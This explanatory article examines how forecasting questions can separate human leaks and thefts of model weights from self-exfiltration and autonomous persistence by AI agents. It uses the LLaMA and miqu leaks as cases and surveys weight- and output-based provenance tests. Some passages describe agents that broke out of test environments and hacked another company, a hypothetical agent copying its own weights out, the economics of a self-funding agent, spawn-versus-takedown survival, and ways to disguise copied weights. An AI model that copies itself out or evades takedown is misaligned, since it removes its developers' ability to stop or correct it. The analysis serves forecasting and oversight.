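# Telling leaked or stolen AI models from autonomous AI persistence in forecasting questions

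## What it means for a model to leave its developer's control

A commercial AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, normally runs on computers that its developer owns or rents. The developer can change the model, watch how people use it and switch it off. A model has left its developer's control when a copy runs somewhere the developer can do none of this. This can happen when people copy the model's files, with or without permission, and people have already done so. In principle, an AI system could also copy its own files to outside computers and keep itself running there. A full escape by an AI system was still hypothetical in October 2026, according to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), although agents had by then broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

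The distinction matters in forecasting because someone later has to decide whether each predicted event happened, and everyday language blurs it. In July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, ABC News ran the story under the headline *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). A technology law scholar objected in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* that headlines about rogue agents wrongly suggest the companies could have done little about it.

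### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training until the model predicts text well. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the word in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* for all the parameters that a model learns in training, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their number in the billions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for producing the weights of models whose developers keep them private. The weights are stored in what amounts to "a single computer file", in the words of *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models. Anyone who obtains that file can, for practical purposes, use the model as if they had trained it themselves.

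Whoever has the file still needs a machine with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to do the arithmetic. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, which anyone with the money can rent. Smaller models run on much less. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is about 17 minutes for a paragraph of 400 tokens. The experiment shows that a model can run on cheap hardware, but gives little evidence about whether it would be useful there.

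*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that there is "no undo button" for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The same is true of leaked or stolen weights, because anyone who has the file can copy it and pass it on indefinitely. A company can ask a website to take down a link, but it cannot reach the copies people have already saved, and it will often not know where they are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes their spread and use hard to track.

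### Holding the weights and using the service

Most people who use the best-known models never have access to the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call on another), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported OpenAI's statement in October 2023 that only it and its partner Microsoft held the weights of its most capable models, and that it gave outsiders access through an API so that the weights "remain controlled".

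When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can filter what goes in and what comes out, and can close users' accounts. Anthropic banned accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could have supported work on biological weapons, and CBS News attributes the bans in part to the closed system. A person who runs a model from its weights has no account to close, and can fine-tune the model (retrain it a little) to remove its refusals. People have done this to thousands of open-weight text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

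The operator of a copy is the person or group that runs it, pays for its computing and can stop it. When customers use a model through the developer's API, the developer is the operator, no matter how many customers give the model instructions. Once the weights are outside the developer's control, anyone who starts a copy is its operator, and there may be thousands of operators.

### Leak, theft, self-exfiltration and autonomous persistence

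A model leaks when someone with authorized access to its weights passes them to people who lack that access. For example, a researcher who received a model for study might upload its weights to a public forum.

Theft occurs when a person or group without authorized access takes the weights, for example by hacking into a company's storage and downloading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights are exposed to theft while a model is being served, because developers run it on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places, and the file there stays unchanged over millions of requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in a chip's memory, concentrates on this stage for that reason. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, put OpenAI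 and Anthropic at or just below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of that story, this rating means their security is enough to repel ordinary attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states.

A reported intrusion also may not amount to theft, or at least may not prove it. Intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for other firms, reached some customers' partly built models in 2026, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. The article reports access, but a forecasting question about theft would depend on whether the intruders took a copy.

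In self-exfiltration, a model acting as an agent (carrying out a chain of actions with software tools) copies its own weights out of its developer's systems without a human directing it to. For example, a coding agent working inside its developer's network might upload its own weight files to an outside server although nobody gave it that task. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) already listed at least three ways a dangerous model's weights could leave company computers, including the model copying itself to an external server and the company choosing to publish them.

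Autonomous persistence means that an AI system keeps itself running outside its developer's control without depending on a human operator. For example, an agent might sell articles online, rent servers with the income and carry on after the person who started it has lost interest. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest treatment in the literature. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent system that gets and spends the resources for its own operation and needs no continuing human participation. The definition also requires the agent to adapt its own tools and strategies when conditions change, which autonomous persistence does not strictly require.

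### Four facts that "outside its developer's control" runs together

Leak, theft and self-exfiltration describe how a copy of a model left its developer's control, while autonomous persistence describes what the copy does afterwards. A stolen copy can therefore also persist autonomously, and using a single phrase for all these terms hides at least four separate facts about a case.

How the copy got out and who runs it now are separate questions. The developer and whoever had access hold the evidence of how it got out. A thief may never start the model, or may sell it to someone who does, and a copy that exfiltrated itself might end up with a human operator who found it on a server and kept it running.

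Whether the copy would keep running if every human stopped helping is largely a question about money. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent that pays its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the revenue that the agent can expect over some period and C_op is its operating cost over the same period: the model's own computing, outside tools, servers, payment fees and the waste from failed attempts. They cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about one dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week without pause. The figures come from different systems and leave out most of the other costs, so they do not show that any agent has broken even. They do show that the gap need not be enormous. Qu and colleagues themselves, writing in April 2026, found only limited evidence that agents could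 support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

No system passes this test if it is read literally, because people run the power stations. Even an agent built on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, lasts only as long as somebody keeps the chain running, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) acknowledges. "Helping" is therefore best read as deliberate support. A person who tops up a program's account because they want it to continue is helping in this sense, but a cloud company that rents the program a server without knowing its customer is a program is not. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 fail this test, since somebody else had paid for every machine they used, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*.

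Then there is the matter of whether anyone can stop it, and here a self-funding agent may turn out to be quite fragile. If it lives on one rented server, the hosting company can end it by shutting down that server, whatever the agent's bank balance. Copying changes this. In the notation of Qu and colleagues, a family of copies survives when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

which means that new working copies appear faster than people remove old ones. If defenders shut down ten copies a day and the system starts twelve, the family grows by two a day. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control in similar terms, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Those three verbs can come apart as well: a developer might fail to direct an agent for days and still be able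 to pull the plug.

| | Leak | Theft | Autonomous persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the copy get out? | A person with permitted access passed it on | A person or group without permitted access took it | By any route, including self-exfiltration, a leak, a theft or the developer's own release |
| Who runs it? | Anyone who obtains the file and has the hardware | The thief, or whoever gets the file from the thief | No human operator |
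| Would it keep running if every human stopped helping? | No, unless someone sets it up to support itself | No, with the same exception | Yes, while it can obtain computing |
| Can anyone stop it? | Each operator can stop their own copy; nobody can recall all the copies | As with a leak, though a thief who shares nothing may hold the only outside copy | Perhaps a hosting company that finds it; this gets harder as copies multiply |

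The phrase "nobody can stop it" is most likely to mislead in the bottom row. Once a model leaks, nobody can recall it, but every running copy has an owner who can shut it down.

### How a forecasting question works

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes questions about future events and collects probabilities from its users. Many questions are binary, in the form "Will X happen by this date?". The resolution criteria, written below the headline, state the conditions under which the question settles as Yes or No. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because they determine what forecasters are predicting and how the platform will score their predictions. If the background text conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

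The resolver is the person or panel that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, although for the most important questions the platform may name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide. The question text should also state a deadline. On Metaculus, "before 2030" means before 1 January 2030 in Coordinated Universal Time, unless the author names another time zone. The question resolves Yes if an event that fits the criteria happens before the deadline, and No otherwise.

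Metaculus can also resolve a question as Ambiguous or annul it, and it scores neither outcome. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict. Metaculus annuls a question when what happened is known but the question gives no clear way to classify it, or when the question rested on an assumption that proved false. If a copy of a model turns up on an unknown server and nobody can establish how it got there, a question about self-exfiltration may resolve as Ambiguous. If the whole history is known but the question's author never said whether a leak counts, annulment is more likely.

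Resolvers will also do only a limited amount of investigation. Metaculus' *Question writing* describes a policy of rejecting questions that would take more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time, unless they are important enough to justify it. Working out who controls an unidentified server can take far longer.

### A wording that a shared file would satisfy

Read literally, the question "Will an AI model run outside its developer's control before 2030?" would resolve Yes if an employee with permitted access to a model posted a file-sharing link to its weights, and one stranger downloaded the file and ran it on a rented machine. The developer would not control that copy, although the model would have done nothing to cause the leak. Many readers of the question will instead picture a system that nobody can shut down.

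Something very like this had already happened by March 2023, when people outside Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model. A question can be hard to resolve if the event it asks about happened before it opened. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Facebook would add a certain feature before 2026, which resolved as Ambiguous because the feature turned out to exist already when the question opened. A hypothetical question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city, by contrast, clearly means the next one after 1945. Neither approach fixes the wording about AI models, because the first case has already happened and the next will probably occur within days, when someone downloads a new open-weight model.

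This ambiguity can hurt forecasters' scores. A forecaster who reads the question as being about autonomous persistence might reasonably answer 20%, while one who has leaks in mind might say 80% or more. In Metaculus's worked example of a five-day question that resolves Yes, a forecaster who stays at 80% throughout gains 70 points, and one who holds 20% for four of the days loses 68. Here that difference would come from how each forecaster read a phrase. Averaging their answers wouldn't help, because the average wouldn't estimate the probability of either event.

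Loose wording causes similar problems in questions about everyday subjects. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle it. The words "run", "outside" and "control" are no clearer. Adding "without the developer's permission" would exclude open-weight releases, but the question would still resolve Yes because of the employee's link.

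## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered them under a noncommercial licence to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, and said it would decide on access case by case. Researchers wanted the models because they were small for their quality. Meta claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on numerous benchmarks. According to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, that version could run on a single data-centre chip that costs a few dollars an hour to rent.

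It is unclear how strictly Meta vetted applicants. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reports that many people, including industry researchers, complained that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* reports that comments on Reddit suggested Meta granted access without much questioning. Both could be true if Meta was handling many applications in a week.

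Meta emailed approved applicants a signed link, a web address containing a code that permits the download. Following the setup instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, applicants pasted the link into a small script and ran it to download the weights. The leaker seems to have done this and then shared the folder with the script still in it.

### The torrent and the pull request

An account named "llamanon" posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a long-running thread about AI chatbots. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server that a company could get shut down. The Verge dates the post to Friday, 3 March, as does CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45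 on Thursday evening in India, which was still Thursday morning in New York, so time zones do not explain the difference. The difference matters little here, but it could affect a forecasting question whose deadline fell between the two dates.

Someone then opened a pull request, a public proposal to change files, in Meta's own repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", it proposed adding the torrent link next to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the approval process. 80 Level credited the leaker with the request, though anyone with a GitHub account could have opened it. A second pull request linked to another set of weights.

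Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, described his part in the leak in an interview with The Verge, which he published in full. He started the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found a working link to Meta's server in one of the files that had already arrived. He announced the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser also decided to put his own copy online, and 90 minutes later he had the files on a storage service that charges nothing for outgoing traffic. He guessed that thousands of people downloaded them, because an announcement had more than 140,000 views.

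According to Presser's notes on the download, the four models total 235,164,838,073 bytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A server in Chicago downloaded all four in 98 minutes.

### Meta's statement and the takedown requests

Meta did not deny the leak in its statement to the press. It said that it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It still believed that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* attributed the statement to a spokesperson, and The Verge to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI. Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would not give up its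 open research practices.

Meanwhile, people were uploading copies to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Meta asked for their removal. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, posted one of these requests on the page it concerned and asked the page's owner and Meta to reply publicly. In the request, Meta called the page an unauthorised distribution that infringed its copyright or was otherwise improper. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights.

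A contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about Presser's repository on 20 March 2023, more than two weeks after the torrent appeared. The contractor alleged that most of the repository's forks (copies under other users' accounts) infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository offered a script for downloading the weights from a storage service elsewhere, so the removal made the files harder to find but did not delete them. The Hugging Face page for Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a converted copy of the smallest model, lists a torrent of all the sizes with a label dated 4 April, two weeks after the GitHub notice.

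### Who leaked it

The press reports of March 2023 identify the leaker only by username. Presser thought the leaker was not a Meta employee but an outside applicant who had received a download link from Meta and decided to share the files. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, also thought the most likely source was someone with early access. Presser had no inside knowledge of Meta's process and said only how it "probably" worked, but he had found the link himself.

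Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put the code left in the torrent there to catch leakers, and that Meta had taken no action over the following days. Presser's explanation seems more likely. He said the code was part of a personal download link, so Meta could have identified the leaker by comparing it with the links it had sent out. Whether Meta did so is not public.

Even without a name, the evidence that people had leaked the model was strong within about a week:

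- An account posted the torrent on a message board, in a thread where people were already trading advice about chatbots, and somebody repeated the link on GitHub.
- Meta had given the weights to a limited group of outsiders and had a record of their applications. A link that it had sent to one of them was inside the torrent.
- The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one for The Verge and found that they matched. Presser's download also matched the torrent file for file.
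- Meta did not deny the leak, and it demanded the removal of the copies as its own property.

The link is the strongest evidence because it ties the torrent to a particular email from Meta. The company's silence on the origin of the files is weaker evidence, since firms often decline to comment for legal reasons. The matching files prove that the weights were Meta's, but they would also have matched if a thief had taken them.

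No one publicly ruled out that last possibility. The person who posted the torrent may not have been the person who received the link. If an intruder took the email from an approved applicant's mailbox, the leak would be a theft. A leak by an applicant who gave a false identity would be harder to classify, because Meta would have granted the access, but under false pretenses. Meta's phrase about circumventing the approval process is consistent with any of these scenarios.

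Three months after the leak, basic information about it was still missing. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had against public distribution, and whether it had tracked where the model went. They put "leak" in quotation marks in their opening sentence, and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely because it had so few protections.

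### The four facts in this case

A person, not the model, passed on the LLaMA weights, but it is unclear whether that person had permission to hold them. The answer to a forecasting question about theft would depend on whether they did, but the answer to one about a model copying itself would not.

Many people ran the model, and some described how. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a Based Chatbot* reported that Alfredo Ortega, an information security engineer, used it to run a chatbot on Discord, a group-chat service. One user of the forum Hacker News ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a rented chip for $1.50 an hour, and another enthusiast got the smallest version to produce several words a second on a desktop processor. Nobody has a full list of these operators, but we can be confident that every copy had one, because LLaMA could do nothing until a person loaded it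 onto a machine and typed something.

For the same reason, LLaMA would not have kept running if every human had stopped helping. The model repeatedly predicted the next word in a sequence. It had no account, money or software tools with which to rent a server. The Hacker News user's setup would have cost $36 a day and would have stopped when the user stopped paying. Presser imagined connecting such a model to a telephone to book his doctor's appointments, but a person would still have had to build that connection and pay for the machine.

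LLaMA also seems to have been poorly suited to keeping itself running without human help. Presser found that it repeated itself endlessly with Meta's default settings, and when Vice asked Ortega's bot who won the Second World War, the answer began with the number 40,579,371. Presser got much better results after changing the settings, so some of the early reports probably understated the model's abilities, but nothing in them suggests that it could manage a server.

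The people running copies of the model could stop them. Ortega could switch off his bot, and the Hacker News user could end the rental. Meta could do neither. Its one quick success was closing the link to its own server, but Presser and others had already used that link.

Writers at the time nevertheless described the leak as an escape. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Meta's release as ending with the model's "escape into the wild", and The Verge wrote of "a LLaMA on the loose". Writers at both publications knew that a user had posted a torrent. A resolver who searched the news for reports of an escaped AI model would find these articles and would need to read past the metaphor to see that a person had leaked the model.

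### The argument over harm

People who objected to the leak mostly feared fraud. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers to prepare for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and thought that opening up such models had been a terrible idea. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote in their letter that ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from a supposed son begging for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. The senators added that Meta, unlike the company behind a centralised model, could not update LLaMA in response to abuse.

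They also conceded much to the other side, including that open access lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that keeping AI expertise in a few firms could stifle competition. Most of their evidence of actual misuse involved other systems, such as Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator used to make violent and sexual images, and the closed ChatGPT, used to write malware and phishing messages. The LLaMA examples they cited were far less serious than the wave of crime they warned of. People had automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers.

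In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who write about exaggerated claims for AI, doubted that a wave of disinformation was coming. They argued that producing disinformation was already very cheap, so a better text generator would not remove the main obstacle. They agreed that LLaMA was the most capable language model available to the public, but said that models only slightly weaker had been available for years. They knew of no documented cases of malicious use, not counting students' cheating and AI-written spam, which they thought were not intended to cause harm. They worried most about a model holding a persuasive personal conversation with its target.

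Presser compared the alarm to the one over GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. In his view, GPT-2 had caused no wide harm. He thought that distributing models like LLaMA might become dangerous within the next ten years but was not yet. Di Ferrante welcomed open systems as a check on monopoly. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, thought the leak would damage trust between companies and the academics they share research with, and make companies less willing to share. She also pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version.

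Judging by the evidence the two senators could assemble by June, the sceptics seem closer to right in the short run. That evidence cannot show that LLaMA did no harm, because a victim of a fraudulent message would have no way of knowing which model wrote it. It also concerns a weak model from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what would follow the leak of a much stronger one.

### What followed

Programmers quickly made LLaMA easier to use. The smallest model at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, but within days someone had run it on a mid-range gaming card by storing its numbers less precisely. Users on 4chan wrote a step-by-step guide for newcomers. The models soon became small enough to run on a laptop, and training became much faster, according to Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs*. Biderman's point about hardware therefore weakened within months, at least for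 the smaller models.

After the leak, Meta kept publishing its models' weights. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, followed by Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. It is hard to tell how much the leak influenced these releases. Meta had defended open research before and after it, and the senators noted that the company's chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to its commercial success. But the leak could also have encouraged Meta to release more weights by showing how many people wanted them.

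The new releases made an outside copy of a model weaker evidence of a leak. In March 2023, anyone running LLaMA without Meta's approval almost certainly had leaked files, either from the torrent or from a copy of it. From July, someone running Llama 2 might have downloaded it with Meta's permission. Someone could also train those weights further in private and lose control of the result.

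## The miqu leak of January 2024 and how the model was identified

Ten months after the LLaMA leak, Mistral, an AI company in Paris, lost control of a model it had built on Meta's openly released Llama 2. On or about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b without saying who had made it. An anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. In *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev described the upload as the "first model in the potential series" and said it used Mistral's prompt format (the markers that show a model where a user's message begins and ends). Three days later, Mistral's chief executive explained where the model came from. Until then, people trying to identify it had only its files and its answers as evidence.

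### Quantised files

The upload contained three versions of the same model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. The model has about 69 billion parameters, which would take up 138 gigabytes at the commonly used 16 bits each. Miqu Dev's files were smaller because somebody had quantised the model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it would run on cheaper machines.

Quantising software typically splits the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest step on that scale. Four bits allow 16 steps, so if a block's steps run from −0.8 to 0.7 in tenths, a weight of 0.3421 becomes 0.3. The largest miqu file averages about 5.7 bits per weight, although it is labelled as five-bit, partly because the scales also take up space.

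A user called 152334H converted the five-bit version back to the 16-bit format, which is easier to train further, but the conversion could not restore the digits lost in rounding. 152334H also asked both versions for the same piece of comic prose. The two answers began with the same 22 words and then diverged, although both versions held the same rounded numbers. Small differences in software can therefore change a model's wording, so a tester who expects identical answers from two copies may wrongly conclude that they are different models.

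### Three days of guessing

VentureBeat reported speculation that Mistral had secretly released the model itself, or that an employee or customer had leaked it. A secret release was plausible because Mistral had released its Mixtral model as a torrent, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* pointed out. Others suspected that a hobbyist had trained Llama 2 to imitate Mistral's models.

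The name and the prompt format were the easiest clues to fake, because anyone can choose a file name and anyone training a model can copy the prompt format of Mistral's published models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

The benchmark scores made a simple prank less likely, since few people could train a model that good. On 30 January a user called N8 Programs, whose post TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, reported that the four-bit version scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well models judge emotions. That was higher than Mistral Medium, whose weights Mistral kept private, and lower than only OpenAI's GPT-4. A post of 31 January, reproduced by the software company Second State, put miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Neither result could identify the model, because unrelated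 models often score about the same.

The strongest public clue was the wording of miqu's answers. On 30 January, a user called Teortaxes said he was "100% convinced" that miqu was the model the website Perplexity Labs offered as Mistral Medium. According to Dataconomy, he argued that a prankster might have trained a model on well-known puzzles, but would hardly have trained it to phrase its answers identically in Russian too. This is strong evidence against a prank, but weaker evidence against distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers, because the trained model can pick up the other's phrasing. A user in *Arch speculations*, a discussion on Hugging Face, thought that a Mistral dataset had probably gone into miqu but could not tell whether miqu itself came from Mistral.

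The model's structure suggested that it was based on Meta's Llama 2. Users in *Arch speculations* noticed that miqu was the same size as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and seemed to have the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. One of them looked for signs of a Mistral model and found no obvious ones, but had not compared the weights because the quantised format made that awkward. Miqu was based on Llama 2, but anyone could download Llama 2, so users could not tell from this who had trained it further. A resolver who had to settle a question about a Mistral leak on 30 January would have had a strong suspicion but no confirmation.

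### Mistral's explanation and response

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole computing cluster, to start work with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first published model. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", presumably among those customers. He did not mention Mistral Medium, so Teortaxes's claim that the leaked model was Mistral Medium still rested on the similarity of their answers.

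Meta had demanded that websites remove LLaMA, but Mensch opened a pull request on miqu's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral. The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed. When a user asked for its removal in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. 152334H attached a licence that forbade merging to a converted version of the model, but Hugging Face's page for that version eventually listed 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges and 14 quantised versions made from it.

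One commenter on Mensch's pull request called miqu a stolen model. If Mensch's account is right, and the customer had allowed the employee to handle the file, miqu was leaked rather than stolen. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported his account without independent evidence for it. Mistral had some reason to blame a customer's employee rather than its own staff, but the account is fairly credible because Mistral also had to admit that it had lost control of a model and had built it on Meta's work.

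### Comparing the weights

A provenance test checks whether an unknown model is, or derives from, a known one. The simplest compares hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Identical files have the same hash, so if Miqu Dev uploaded Mistral's file unchanged, Mistral could have confirmed this in minutes. But Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that any change to the weights changes the hash.

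A test that tolerates small changes takes the weights at the same positions in both models, as two long lists a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by its partner in the other and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A result of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means that their directions are unrelated. Rounding the weights hardly changes the result. For example, the similarity between the weights 0.34, −0.12 and 0.58 and their rounded values of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6 is 0.997.

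Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that does this on samples. To avoid downloading the whole model, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix it samples, always from the same positions. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. They tested the full tool, which combines this score with other signals, on 15 published models and eight candidate parents. It found all 13 true relationships and raised no false alarms among the other 107 pairs. The sample is small, and a tool that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 4% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

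Someone who wants to disguise a copy can shuffle the model's internal units and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but a number-by-number comparison now pairs up the wrong numbers. Thakur and Khoury get round this by multiplying the matrix that feeds a group of units (W_in) by the matrix that reads their output (W_out):

M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the units reorders the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other in the same way, so M stays the same. They then subtract a pattern that training produces in all models of this design, related or not:

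R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices at each layer, averaged over the layers.

Thakur and Khoury set the threshold by scoring the known model against others that were trained independently. They call the unknown model related only if its score is higher than all of those. With n independent models, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1), so seven models guarantee a rate of at most 12.5%, and guaranteeing 1% takes 99. Their method separated every related pair from every unrelated one on benchmarks of small models, and it distinguished three descendants of Llama 2 from seven similar models that other developers had trained from scratch. It treats a distilled model trained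 from fresh weights as unrelated, because that model inherited no weights.

A test of this kind would probably have linked miqu to Llama 2 within hours, but it would also have linked every hobbyist's fine-tuned version of Llama 2 to the original. Identifying miqu as Mistral's model required a copy of that model for comparison, which only Mistral and some of its customers had in January 2024. The score is also the same whichever model is compared with the other, so it cannot show which of two related models came first.

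Even published scores can fail to settle a dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued for days over what this number meant, until somebody compared it with the range for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the derivation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

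### Comparing the answers

When an unknown model is available only as an online service, a tester has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same T random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token:

μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

Unrelated models also agree quite often, so μ means little by itself. The tester therefore measures how often the unknown model agrees with several controls, comparable models known not to be its parents. The suspected parent has to match the unknown model more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain, and the test becomes stricter as the number of controls grows. If the unknown model matches the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 480, the gap is more than six standard errors, which is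 very strong evidence of a relationship. If it matched the parent on only 500, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the tester would find no relationship.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. The test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships between models, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. It misses models that people have retrained heavily, and it can wrongly link two models that different developers trained on similar data.

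Choosing the questions well helps a lot. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions that the known model consistently gets wrong in a way unrelated models rarely do. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, just as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same odd error. They put 40 such questions to the unknown model, rotating the options so that a preference for, say, answer B doesn't distort the result. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained model from the same company matched on only 10.

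Across 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues' test identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same false positive rate, Nikolić and colleagues' test identified 19.4%. Much of the gap came from differences in prompt format between the models. When every model received plain prompts, Zhang and colleagues' test identified 89.8% of the related pairs and the best rival method identified 81.6%.

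With a false alarm rate of 1%, a tester who checks an unknown model against 50 possible parents has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method against anyone trying to evade it. They took their questions from a public set, so an evader could train a model to answer those questions differently. They describe their scores as statistical evidence and advise against accusing anyone on the scores alone.

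These tests would have suited the miqu case in that outsiders could query Mistral Medium without having its weights. But Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related, so a high score would have been consistent with both a leaked Mistral model and a hobbyist's model trained on Mistral's answers. Teortaxes's Russian examples had also left both possibilities open.

### Marks that a developer adds

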